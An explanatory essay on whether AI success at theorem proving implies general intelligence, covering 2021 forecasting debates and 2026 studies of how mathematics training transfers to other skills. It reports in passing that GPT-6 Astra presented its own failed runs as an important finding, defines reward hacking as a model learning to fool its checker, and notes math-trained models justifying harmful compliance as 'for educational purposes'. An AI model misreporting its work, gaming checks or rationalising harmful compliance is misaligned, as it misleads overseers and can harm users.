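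Yudkowsky saw sharper steps on that scale. Science involves making up hypotheses about the real world, so a machine doing it has to model that world. It also has to plan experiments by finding actions that will produce informative results. Proving a given theorem requires neither. He therefore thought that a superhuman prover would plausibly be slower to generalize dangerously than a machine with most other superhuman skills. He thought this especially plausible if a simple network recognized patterns and a separate program did the searching, which is roughly how AlphaProof works.

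Ngo suggested that a machine might have only a shallow grasp of how to affect the world, as GPT-3 had of language. Yudkowsky proposed testing this by giving the machine an example slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails. KataGo fails this test on positions with a large ring. Language models had sometimes done better than one might expect. Yudkowsky thought that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had shown that multiplying 27 by 18 and finding the area of a rectangle 27 meters by 18 meters are very close skills, though it would be easy to imagine a model that could do only the first.

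Yudkowsky gave a similar answer when Ngo imagined an AI that reasons well for a few hours but poorly over a month, because nobody had trained it to reason for longer. As he remembered it, a language model called Transformer-XL was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by this tenfold increase, and Yudkowsky would not have been surprised even by a hundredfold one.

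### How much Yudkowsky conceded

Yudkowsky nevertheless allowed that a machine with a wide memory and a deep search might prove the abc conjecture using only shallow patterns. He assumed that the theorem would be only slightly out of human reach, and that the machine would only have to output a proof that a computer could check, without explaining anything to anyone.

Ngo wanted more than that, since his prover would understand mathematics more deeply than people do. Yudkowsky answered that if training on subjects like mathematics produced only the general ability of a "village idiot", the machine would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about a machine at Einstein's level.

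So they mostly agreed that a narrow machine could prove a theorem that people can't, but disagreed about how far one could push such a machine before it acquired more general abilities. Yudkowsky expected this to happen early. He argued that a hard problem contains many smaller ones, and that training can more easily find a single set of patterns that works on all of them than a separate solution for each.

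The reason is plausible, but it doesn't extend to skills like making handaxes. The smaller problems inside a theorem are mathematical, so the patterns only have to generalize across mathematics. A prover might learn to try special cases, look for symmetries and work backwards from its goal, but apply these habits only to formulas. The habits are useful for almost anything, as Yudkowsky would presumably answer, but a machine also needs to know something about the world before it can use them outside mathematics.

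### Hanson's many tools

Hanson, by contrast, told AI Impacts that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general. Most of the value of ordinary tools is in the specialized ones, and he saw no reason why mental tools should be different. If he is right, a machine could acquire the tools for mathematics and lack nearly all the others. But building it would take more than a few brilliant design ideas, because it would need a great deal of specifically mathematical knowledge.

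Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, gave reasons to think that powerful general insights into how to build a mind are rare. Studies of innovation find that most value comes from many small improvements. Successes in AI had mostly come when computers became cheap enough to run old methods at larger scale. Even Douglas Lenat, whose program EURISKO Yudkowsky admired for its design, had concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, because the more one knows, the faster one learns.

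Yudkowsky pointed out that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which suggests a common cause. Hanson replied that the cause need not be a shared mechanism for thinking. The pattern could also arise because clever people tend to have children with one another, skills support each other, and some brains may have better chemistry. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson attributed our advantage over chimpanzees mainly to our ability to save knowledge that used to be lost with each death. On that view, mathematics is a stock of accumulated tools, and chimpanzees are held back mainly because they can't inherit them.

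Events then seemed to favor Yudkowsky. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version of DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman after three days of self-play. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence against Hanson because the program had a simpler design than its predecessor and didn't use centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson answered that one capable system with one simple tool is little evidence about systems with much broader abilities. GPT-2 and GPT-3, which soon followed, were broader. Daniel Kokotajlo later commented on Yudkowsky's post that much the same was true of them, since a simple design and a lot of computing power beat many specialized programs. Yudkowsky told Ngo that Hanson had not expected anything like GPT-3 to exist.

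The mathematical results of 2026 support about half of each view. One network proves theorems in many branches of mathematics and also writes letters and software, which counts against the large collection of separately built parts that Hanson's picture suggests. But Hanson also wrote in 2011 that future machines would get their abilities mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". That describes today's models well, since they were trained on almost everything people have written about mathematics before they proved anything new.

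A single network can also contain many separate skills. KataGo has one network, but what it learned about ordinary groups of stones did not extend to ring-shaped ones. So we can infer from a simple design that its builders put in little by hand, but not whether the network learned one general ability or thousands of specialized ones.

### "A hair's breadth away"

The strongest claim that mathematics takes general intelligence is that good theorem proving is "a hair's breadth away from full AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning a machine that can do roughly any mental task a person can). The remark appears at the top of a published chat from September 2021 between Yudkowsky and anonymous guests. The transcript credits it to Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though its placement makes it easy to mistake for Yudkowsky's.

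In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) explained why he put the odds of AGI by 2070 at about 85%. Fifteen years earlier, people had said AGI was far away because machines couldn't recognize images, play Go or write simple programs, but machines had since done nearly all of that. When Soares looked for skills that machines still lacked, he came up with theorem proving and programming that is "Actually Good", and he thought good versions of both were almost AGI already.

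Joe Carlsmith, whose report Soares was discussing, was not convinced. People do a huge number of things that machines couldn't do, and Carlsmith saw no reason to expect machines to master them all at about the same time. They might, for example, master short tasks long before long ones. Soares conceded that he had exaggerated slightly in suggesting that no clear milestones were left before AGI, but the exception he gave was theorem proving. He was willing to say that certain kinds of it come "just before the end", which linked theorem proving to AGI more explicitly than before.

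Others expected AI to surpass human mathematicians long before it could automate work broadly. The researcher Jacob Hilton argued in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* that developers were close to generating enough varied problems and translating them reliably into formal language. About a year later, he wrote that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace of progress.

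Soares's remark can't yet be judged as a forecast, because a general-purpose model became the first AI to solve a well-known open problem only in May 2026, and seven months is too short to tell whether AGI will follow closely. The remark is also hard to test as a claim about what mathematics requires, because Soares excluded "bad" theorem proving without saying what counts as bad. A program that proves the Riemann hypothesis with a collaborator's help is surely good by the standards of 2021. If we call every prover "bad" until AGI arrives, no evidence could count against the claim.

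### When success is evidence of generality

Both sides would agree on how to reason about a machine if all we knew was that it could do mathematics. Success is evidence that the machine is general only to the extent that a narrow machine would have been less likely to succeed. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds after = odds before × P(success | general) / P(success | narrow).

The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If general and narrow machines are equally likely to succeed, it is 1, and success is no evidence about which kind we have.

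Suppose that 100 machines attempt research mathematics, and that 20 of them are general and 80 are narrow. Half of the general ones succeed. How much a success tells us then depends on the narrow ones:

| | If mathematics is very hard for narrow machines | If it is only a little harder for them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a general machine succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a narrow machine succeeds | 5% | 40% |
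| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 1.25 |
| General machines that succeed | 10 | 10 |
| Narrow machines that succeed | 4 | 32 |
| Chance that a successful machine is general | 71% | 24% |

The chance was 20% before we learned of the success. It rises to 71% in the first case and barely changes in the second, even though general machines do equally well in both. So the argument depends on having a reason to think that a narrow machine would be bad at mathematics, not just that a general one would be good at it.

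Our experience with people gives us no reason to think that proving theorems takes general intelligence. The abilities seem to belong together because everyone who proves theorems can also hold a conversation and find their way home, but there is no one who can only prove theorems to compare them with. So we can't learn from human mathematicians how often a narrow machine would succeed, just as we couldn't learn this about chess machines from human players in 1958.

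The ratio also depends on the level of mathematics. It was probably below 1 for Olympiad geometry in 2024, since AlphaGeometry's small, specialized network did far better than GPT-4 did with the same kind of engine. Success at Olympiad geometry would therefore have been a sign that the machine was narrow, as a win against Kasparov was in 1997. AlphaProof's score suggests that the ratio was not very high for other Olympiad problems either. Nobody knows the ratio for research mathematics, because nobody has trained a narrow system on the scale of Claude or Astra.

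### General first, mathematical later

We don't need to infer broad abilities from theorems for the machines that actually succeeded. People were using Claude to write letters and programs long before it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If we are already sure that a machine has broad abilities, a theorem can't make us surer, whatever the likelihood ratio is.

Their success is only weak evidence that they needed those abilities for mathematics. The first winners were bound to be general if mathematics requires a general system, but they were likely to be general even if it doesn't, because companies put most of their money into general-purpose models. If the chance of a general winner in the second case was 90%, the likelihood ratio is 1 to 0.9, and someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should raise their probability that mathematics requires a general system from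 50% to about 53%. If companies had put equal effort into narrow systems with equally good prospects, that chance would have been 50%, and the same result would have raised the person's probability to 67%.

None of the predictions from 2021 fits this record very well. The closest thing to Ngo's prover is AlphaProof, which only writes Lean and shows no sign of having goals, but it supports him only up to the level of the Olympiad. The more ambitious machine he described, which would understand mathematics more deeply than any person and understand nothing else, doesn't exist. It's also unclear whether the general models understand mathematics that deeply, since most of those that Aggarwal and colleagues tested failed to recognize homology in a table of numbers.

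Yudkowsky's concession looks more accurate than his objection. Several of the proofs of 2026 combined known tools from distant fields, and the models found them by drawing on an enormous memory and reasoning at great length. That resembles the wide memory and deep search he imagined for the abc conjecture. But he was picturing a machine that learned from self-play, and a few of the proofs contained constructions that experts called new. His broader view is harder to judge because it included few predictions about timing. In a later conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, which abilities would come before AGI. Yudkowsky couldn't think of a particular prediction and said his model of the future didn't especially equip him to make one.

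The history of language models also fits poorly with the comparison to red and blue cars. That comparison was about a machine that learns mathematics and gains other abilities without anyone intending it, but language models gained the general abilities first. By 2023 they could write essays and programs and discuss almost any subject, yet they were still poor at hard mathematics. If mathematical and general ability were as similar as a red car and a blue one, the models' general ability should have made them good at mathematics too. Instead, developers had to add a great deal of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

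Yudkowsky, who considered GPT-3 a mass of shallow patterns, could reply that the early models were never really driving, and that models learned to drive only when training forced them to solve hard problems. If so, the training that made them good at mathematics should also have made them better at unrelated tasks, and researchers can measure whether it did.

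## Does training on mathematics improve other abilities?

Training a language model on mathematics usually makes it better at some other kinds of reasoning, but much less than training on them directly does. The published experiments used far weaker models than the ones that proved famous theorems in 2026.

### What a clean test needs

A clean test is to train a copy of a model on mathematics only and compare it with the original on other subjects. Training further copies on something else helps separate the effect of mathematics from the effect of extra training in general. *GlyphBench* (2026), which presents a collection of games for training language models, did this with a small version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. It trained separate copies on games, mathematics and programming, then tested them all on the same reasoning problems.

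Comparing commercial models can't replace such a test, because their makers change many things between versions. If a new model is better at both mathematics and law, training on mathematics may have improved its legal ability, or the company may have added more legal material to the training data.

Even open models with published training data are hard to compare. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 of them with the models they came from. Three started from the same model and had further training only on mathematics. Outside mathematics, one gained 1.7 percentage points, one lost 1.3 and one lost 0.3. Their developers had used different problems and settings, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of training on mathematics.

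Help from a stronger model during training is another complication. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) describes experiments in which a teacher model guided a student model's answers word by word. Students trained only on programming or science questions generally improved at mathematics too, because the teacher's guidance passed on its mathematical skill. A student trained this way on mathematics might likewise pick up the teacher's other skills.

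Finally, a model can score badly because it doesn't answer in the required form. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics alone. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, rose from 9.2% to 45.7%. Most questions on that test have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. The model could hardly have learned that much history and biology from mathematics problems. More likely, the original model could already answer many of the questions but rarely did so in a form the grading program could read.

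### Copying solutions and practicing

The best-known clean test is by Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They started with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fresh from pretraining and trained copies of it in different ways on the same set of mathematics problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means that it learned to reproduce solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Another practiced by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. These are some of the scores, in percent:

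| Test | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical exam questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
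| Spotting made-up facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods greatly improved mathematics, science and planning. But supervised fine-tuning made the model worse at everything else in the table, while reinforcement learning made it at least slightly better at everything. Some of the losses may be failures to answer properly. The last test asks for a yes or no, so guessing would score about 50%, but the fine-tuned model scored 2.3%.

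Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing models using a "transferability index", the average percentage gain on other tasks divided by the average percentage gain in mathematics. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently scored higher. But the index can mislead, because a low starting score inflates a percentage gain. A third copy of the 14-billion-parameter model, which learned from solutions without long reasoning, has an index of 742% for other reasoning tasks. Nearly all of that comes from the planning test, where its score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. The same model got worse at programming and medicine.

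### Why practice does less damage

Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning transfers better because it changes the model less. Suppose the larger model begins a solution with "Hmm", which the smaller model would do only once in 1,000 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning on that solution makes "Hmm" more likely whether or not it helps. In reinforcement learning with eight attempts at each problem, "Hmm" would appear about once in 125 problems and become more likely only if those attempts scored better than the others. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly adjusts how often the model does things it already does.

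The measurements fit this explanation. Huan and colleagues calculated the KL divergence, which measures how far a model's word probabilities have moved from the original's, with zero meaning no change. On instruction-following tasks, it was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 for the copy that learned from short solutions. They also asked two of the trained models to write a resignation email. Compared with the original model's preferences, reinforcement learning had shifted 14 tokens in the reply, including "formally". Supervised fine-tuning had shifted 158, including many cases of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are more suited to working through a mathematics problem than to an email.

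Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They built a model with a billion parameters from scratch, so its history was fully known, and then trained it on mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its scores on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged.

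*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) breaks reasoning down into skills such as calculating, listing all the cases and finding mistakes. Training on mathematics with reinforcement learning left models with a more even mix of these skills, whereas supervised fine-tuning often strengthened one or two and weakened others. Neither method helped much with tasks that need little reasoning.

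### Was the comparison fair?

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the gap between the methods had more to do with the training data and the length of training. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the supervised part of the experiment with the same 14-billion-parameter model and about 20,000 long solutions. After one pass through the solutions, they also found limited gains in programming and science and a loss in following instructions. After eight passes, the scores that had fallen recovered and exceeded the original model's. Programming rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, and graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3%.

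The model's answers grew very long early in training, then got shorter as its scores recovered. It seems to have imitated the style of careful reasoning before learning to reason carefully. Repeating solutions helped more than adding new ones. With the same number of training steps, the model scored 59.9% on science after seeing 2,500 solutions eight times each, and 46.8% after seeing 20,000 solutions once.

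Hou and colleagues found a different imbalance, in the number of solutions used for each problem. Their reinforcement learning used eight attempts, while supervised fine-tuning normally uses one solution. When they gave supervised fine-tuning as many solutions as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it did about as well as reinforcement learning on general reasoning, and it did better with a suitable mixture of sources.

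These results are compatible with the explanation based on staying close to the original model. In the best mixture, 90% of the solutions came from a copy of the same model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Training on solutions from a stronger but less similar model produced less transfer. But the results show that transfer isn't unique to reinforcement learning, since a model can also get it by copying enough of the right material.

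### Specialized intuitions or general habits?

In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Hilton gave a reason to expect little transfer from mathematics to other abilities. He argued that as machines pass human level and move into specialist areas, their progress will depend increasingly on "carefully-tuned specialist intuitions". For example, a feel for which number system will solve a problem about distances doesn't help with a contract. Hilton added that specialized mathematical ability seems to transfer little in people, and that machine learning generally transfers worse than people do. He still thought transfer was a significant possibility, and that reasoning models might already be showing it.

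Research on people mostly supports Hilton. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth reported that practice at one task, such as estimating the areas of rectangles, helped people surprisingly little with similar tasks. In the 1920s Thorndike tested thousands of American high-school students twice, a year apart. The subjects they took, including mathematics, made very little difference to how much their general reasoning improved.

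Later reviews of studies that compared chess lessons with an equally new activity found that the lessons had close to zero effect on academic and cognitive skills. A 2016 meta-analysis by Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, which combined 24 studies of schoolchildren, had found an average improvement of about a third of a standard deviation. But hardly any of those studies gave the comparison group such an activity, so the gain may have come from excitement or extra attention.

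The reply to Hilton is that mathematics also teaches general habits, such as checking one's work and abandoning an approach that isn't working. The essay *A prediction on AI and mathematics* predicts that mathematical ability will "generalize far", but offers no data. Ren and colleagues have some data from training models on worked solutions to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. To make 21 from 3, 4 and 9, a player might try 3 + 4 + 9 = 16, which is too small, then 4 × 9 − 3 = 33, which is too large, and then find 3 × 4 + 9 = 21. The game requires almost no mathematical knowledge but a lot of trial and error.

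They compared this with training on real mathematics problems after deleting the long reasoning and keeping only a tidy final solution. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the scores were:

| Training material | Contest mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% |
| Mathematics, tidy solutions only | 17.0% | 48.3% | 40.3% |
| Countdown, with trial and error | 41.7% | 53.0% | 43.8% |
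| Mathematics, with trial and error | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% |

Training on Countdown, a toy game, with the trial and error left in helped more than training on real mathematics without it, even on contest mathematics. This is good evidence that habits of trial and error transfer, though training on mathematics with trial and error helped even more. The result also depended on the model. Training on Countdown raised the contest score of an older 20-billion-parameter model only from 1.7% to 2.3%, and Ren and colleagues suspect that weaker models copy the length of the reasoning without learning the method.

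Training on logic puzzles can also improve a model's mathematical ability. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on puzzles in which every clue must hold at once. Before this training, the model solved 16% of a set of very hard mathematics problems at least once in 32 attempts, and afterwards it solved 36%.

A habit learned in training can also transfer to tasks where it does harm. *Gym-V* (2026) reports that training on one visual puzzle or game gave limited help with others and sometimes made the model worse at them. Training on geometry puzzles slightly lowered scores on puzzles about algorithms, probably because the model had learned to read off an answer when it needed to work through the steps. Ren and colleagues found that training on long mathematical reasoning made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The models justified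 complying in their reasoning, for example by saying that the answer was "for educational purposes". The effect was much smaller when the training solutions left out the reasoning.

How a model practices can matter as much as the subject. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that practiced proving theorems with the help of textbooks. Those that learned to look things up in the books on their own also got better at searching for information and at learning from unfamiliar documents. Models that always received a fixed selection of passages did not improve at either, and they scored below the original model on the search test.

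Hilton and those who expect transfer may each be right about a different stage of training. Most of these experiments used school and contest problems, and many started with models that had not yet learned to reason at length. Such models can still gain general reasoning habits from mathematics, but a model that already has those habits may gain little from more mathematics except specialized intuition. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the gap between gains in mathematics and gains elsewhere widened as training continued, then leveled off.

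### Which abilities gain, and by how much

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, measured how much of the benefit of training a model directly on a subject can be obtained by training it on mathematics instead. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on 5,000 problems from one subject. One subject was logic, with problems about an island where some people always tell the truth and the rest always lie.

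| Test | Points gained from mathematics | Points gained from the tested subject |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 9.0 | 27.3 |
| Logic problems | 9.0 | 76.6 |
| Other puzzles | 3.8 | 26.7 |

Training on mathematics provided about a third of the benefit of direct training in science, an eighth in logic and a seventh in puzzles. If these subjects required nearly the same skills as mathematics, the two kinds of training would have helped almost equally. Even the science gain may overstate the transfer. The science test has four options per question, and training on mathematics raised the score from 10.7% to 19.6%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing. Training order also mattered, as a model trained on science and then mathematics saw its science score fall by 12.9 points.

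Transfer in the other direction was much stronger. Training on the logic problems improved mathematics by 24.2 points, almost as much as the 25.7 from training on mathematics itself. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) saw the same asymmetry across six subjects. Mathematics, programming and science improved after training on other subjects, while logic, predicting what a program will do and reading tables improved mainly when models trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues think models see so much mathematics, code and science during pretraining that almost any practice in reasoning brings out what they already know, which would explain some of the apparent transfer.

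In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on mathematics. One was fresh from pretraining, and the other had already learned to follow instructions. On puzzles that ask who owns what from a list of clues, the first model's score rose from 0.3% to 21.5%, while the second's fell from 31.5% to 29.7%. The first model's gain therefore probably came mostly from learning to answer properly. But the second model's score on puzzles about truth-tellers and liars rose from 10.1% to 25.0%, so mathematics did help it with some kinds of logic.

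Training on mathematics often improves programming, but not reliably. Huan and colleagues' model improved by 10.9 points on contest-style programming. Li and colleagues' first model gained 12 points on one test of short programs and lost 26 on another. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on especially hard mathematics did better on contest mathematics than one trained on a broader mix (21.7% against 15.8%), but worse on simple programming (73.1% against 82.3%).

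Training on mathematics helps least with abilities that depend on specialized knowledge. Hu and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 mathematics problems and found that it improved at mathematics and programming but got worse on a group of tests covering medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. Scores in graduate-level science may improve more than scores in law because more of the science questions involve calculation, though none of these studies tests that explanation directly.

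The few results from larger models don't settle whether transfer grows with size. Cheng and colleagues found nearly the same pattern at 32 billion parameters as at 7 billion. In *ROSS* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model that was trained again on its own attempts at mathematics problems improved on every test of programming and instruction-following its developers tried. But Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the subjects they trained on without a matching gain elsewhere.

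How much training on mathematics improves other abilities depends heavily on the model's earlier training. Models that have only been pretrained often gain ten points or more on other reasoning tests, partly because they learn to answer properly. Hu and colleagues started with models that already answered properly. One gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 in other areas, while another gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 in other areas.

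## How far beyond mathematics does the same method reach?

Even if practice at mathematics does little for a model's other skills, developers can use the same kind of practice to train those skills directly if something can grade the model's attempts. This works best when grading is easy and reliable, as in much of programming and parts of AI research. Most other work is harder to grade, and models are further behind people there, but they are catching up quickly. In about a year, the share of freelance projects that the best model could do to a professional standard rose from 2.5% to 41.3%.

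### Why mathematics suits the method

Four properties of mathematics help the method work: checking is easy and reliable, practice problems are unlimited, failure does no harm, and there is no need to wait for events in the physical world.

Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, and such reliability matters most on hard problems. Suppose a model solves 1% of the problems it attempts, and the checker wrongly accepts 5% of its failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right, but the checker also accepts 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only about one in six rewarded attempts is correct, so training mostly reinforces mistakes. If the model solved half of the problems, about 95% of the attempts the same checker accepted would be correct. A checker that is good enough for easy work can therefore be useless for work at the limit of the model's ability. In practice the problem is worse, because a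 model that happens to find a way to fool the checker will learn to use it again, which researchers call reward hacking.

Practice problems have to be at the right level as well as plentiful, and AlphaProof had 80 million formal statements to choose from.

An easily overlooked advantage of mathematics is that failed attempts are usually harmless. OpenAI's model got no result on about nine in ten of the problems it attempted for the October release, and those failures used up only computing time. A reader of Hilton's 2025 forecast, *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, remarked that it is possible to retry without harm in much of mathematics but in very few real-world jobs.

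Having to wait for results limits how much a model can learn, and adding computers doesn't shorten the wait. Lean can check most proofs within minutes, whereas a company that changes its prices may need three months to see what happens.

### Five other kinds of work

The table compares proving a given theorem with five other kinds of work. The scores are rough: 2 means about as suitable as mathematics, 1 means partly suitable and 0 means hardly suitable.

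| Work | Cheap, reliable checking | Unlimited practice | Harmless failure | No waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a given theorem | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Programming | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AI research | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drug discovery | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Running a business | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Judging essays | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Programming comes closest to mathematics, because a computer can run a new program in seconds and compare its output with the right answer. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a proof is also a program, and the statement it proves describes what the program must produce. For example, the Lean proof `fun a => ⟨a, h a⟩` is a program that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of A together with a proof of B. Another of Hilton's readers inferred that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer.

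That is only true of programs with an exact specification. Suppose a customer wants a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Most software has no complete specification, and tests catch only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought of.

Among current models, too, the best at mathematics isn't the best at software engineering, though the differences are small. Barry and Lee (2026) report in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability, but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Claude models had long been better at software, and worse at mathematics, than their overall level would suggest.

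Some parts of AI research are easier to grade than others. A researcher can test whether a change helps a small model learn faster by training the model with that change, often within hours. Testing whether the change also helps a large model is much more expensive. Choosing experiments and interpreting their results is even harder to grade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra allowed the models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then it presented those failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic check that the code ran and produced a results table would have missed this mistake.

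In drug discovery, a computer can propose molecules without limit, and a laboratory can test whether one binds to its target. But only a trial in patients can show whether it treats the disease. Such trials take years, and a bad drug can hurt people. So a model can practice on the early steps but gets little feedback on whether its molecules treat the disease.

A business has an obvious score, its profit, but profit arrives slowly and depends on competitors, luck and the state of the economy. One good year is weak evidence that a particular decision was wise. Developers can let a model practice in a simulated business, but it then learns how the simulation works, and real customers may behave differently.

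Judging essays has three of the four properties: essays are plentiful, a wrong mark during training harms nobody, and a model can read an essay in seconds. It lacks the fourth, a reliable way to check the mark. Teachers disagree about the same essay, and a model trained to predict their average mark would learn to reproduce their judgment, not improve on it. Adding up a task's scores on the four properties would therefore be misleading, since a zero on one of them can prevent the method from going beyond human level.

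Work can become more suitable for the method if people find a way to replace experiments with calculation. One of Hilton's readers suggested that some industries build and test prototypes only because hiring a mathematician and waiting ten years would cost more. If proofs became cheap, those industries could try dozens of designs a day. The reader couldn't name any such industry, so this is only a possibility to look for.

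### Hilton's forecast and what happened

Hilton thought it plausible that AI would be "vastly superhuman" at mathematics for several years while still doing worse than people at most white-collar jobs. By vastly superhuman he meant that it could formally prove or disprove, within a couple of hours, anything a human mathematician could prove or disprove informally in about ten years. He considered this a serious possibility within four to eight years, and doubted that AI would automate more than a few percent of the economy by 2033.

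He based this on how easily results can be checked. Where computers can grade results easily, as in board games and video games, superhuman AI has usually taken fairly little research. For jobs with vague goals or slow results, companies would eventually have to collect expensive feedback from the real world, and building the means to do so could take years. He thought a lag of two to five years or more was quite plausible.

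According to Hilton, superhuman mathematics needed two further ingredients, along with enough scale:

- **Automatic problem generation.** The problems had to cover most of the mathematics people care about and rise in difficulty in small enough steps to learn from.
- **Reliable translation into formal language.** People state interesting problems in ordinary language, but a checker that reads ordinary language is easier to fool. Translating the problems and solutions would combine human interests with strict checking.

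Mathematics has moved faster than he expected. The average October result took about three hours of computing, and some of the problems had been open for decades. It's hard to tell exactly how close this is to Hilton's standard, because nobody knows which open problems a person could have solved in ten years. The models still fail on most hard problems, including 66 of the 68 in FrontierMath Erdős, but those may take one person more than ten years to solve.

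Translation has also improved enormously. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Translation still isn't fully reliable, since the code in about 13% of the October papers with Lean code left out the main theorem. The models' ability to translate proofs also doesn't show that they learned mathematics that way. The companies haven't published enough about their training to show whether either ingredient was essential.

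One of Hilton's readers doubted that translation into a formal language was necessary. The reader thought developers could instead train AI to check ordinary written proofs, which is mostly how people have learned to prove things. Hilton agreed that formal checking had probably not produced the gold medals of 2025. But he guessed that training still depended on problems with known answers, and there are none to copy once a machine has passed human level.

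This disagreement matters outside mathematics because a model that can learn to check written proofs reliably may also be able to learn to check arguments in fields that have no formal language. If the model needs Lean to check proofs, the method will extend to far fewer fields.

The economic half of the forecast runs to 2033, so it's too early to judge. Hilton deliberately left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, despite considering it very important. The same reader thought the forecast might depend heavily on this exclusion, because fully automating research engineering could make AI progress, say, three times as fast, which would shorten a three-year lag to one year.

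Another explanation for the gap was that models struggled with long tasks rather than unclear ones. In January 2026 Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that models couldn't do any task that takes a person six months, and that mathematics was no exception. He expected models to start doing high-quality mathematical research once they could write software on that scale. Mathematical results came within months, while the freelance work that models still fail at often takes a person much less time than a research paper does. That favors Hilton's explanation, though length probably matters too.

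### FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index

Two tests show how uneven current models are. One is Tier 4, the hardest part of *FrontierMath*, which has 43 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can use up to a million tokens per problem to reason and run programs. It then submits a small program that outputs its answer, which a computer marks right or wrong without requiring a proof.

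The Remote Labor Index measures whether an AI agent can do paid freelance projects, such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. It covers 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The score is the share of projects in which human evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

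GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6.1 Sol has since scored 100% in a test Epoch AI ran on September 29, according to the leaderboard in LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Anthropic reports the best score on the Remote Labor Index, 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Its results also include GPT-6 Astra, at about 21%. So GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every Tier 4 problem but did acceptable work on only about a fifth of the index's freelance projects.

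Relative to human performance, the gap is larger than these percentages show. Most mathematicians could not solve most Tier 4 problems, because the problems come from many specialties, while the freelance projects are ordinary jobs that somebody has already completed for a few hundred dollars. However, the comparison depends heavily on which tests are used. GPT-6 Astra scored only 3% on the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, but that does not mean it is better at graphic design than at mathematics.

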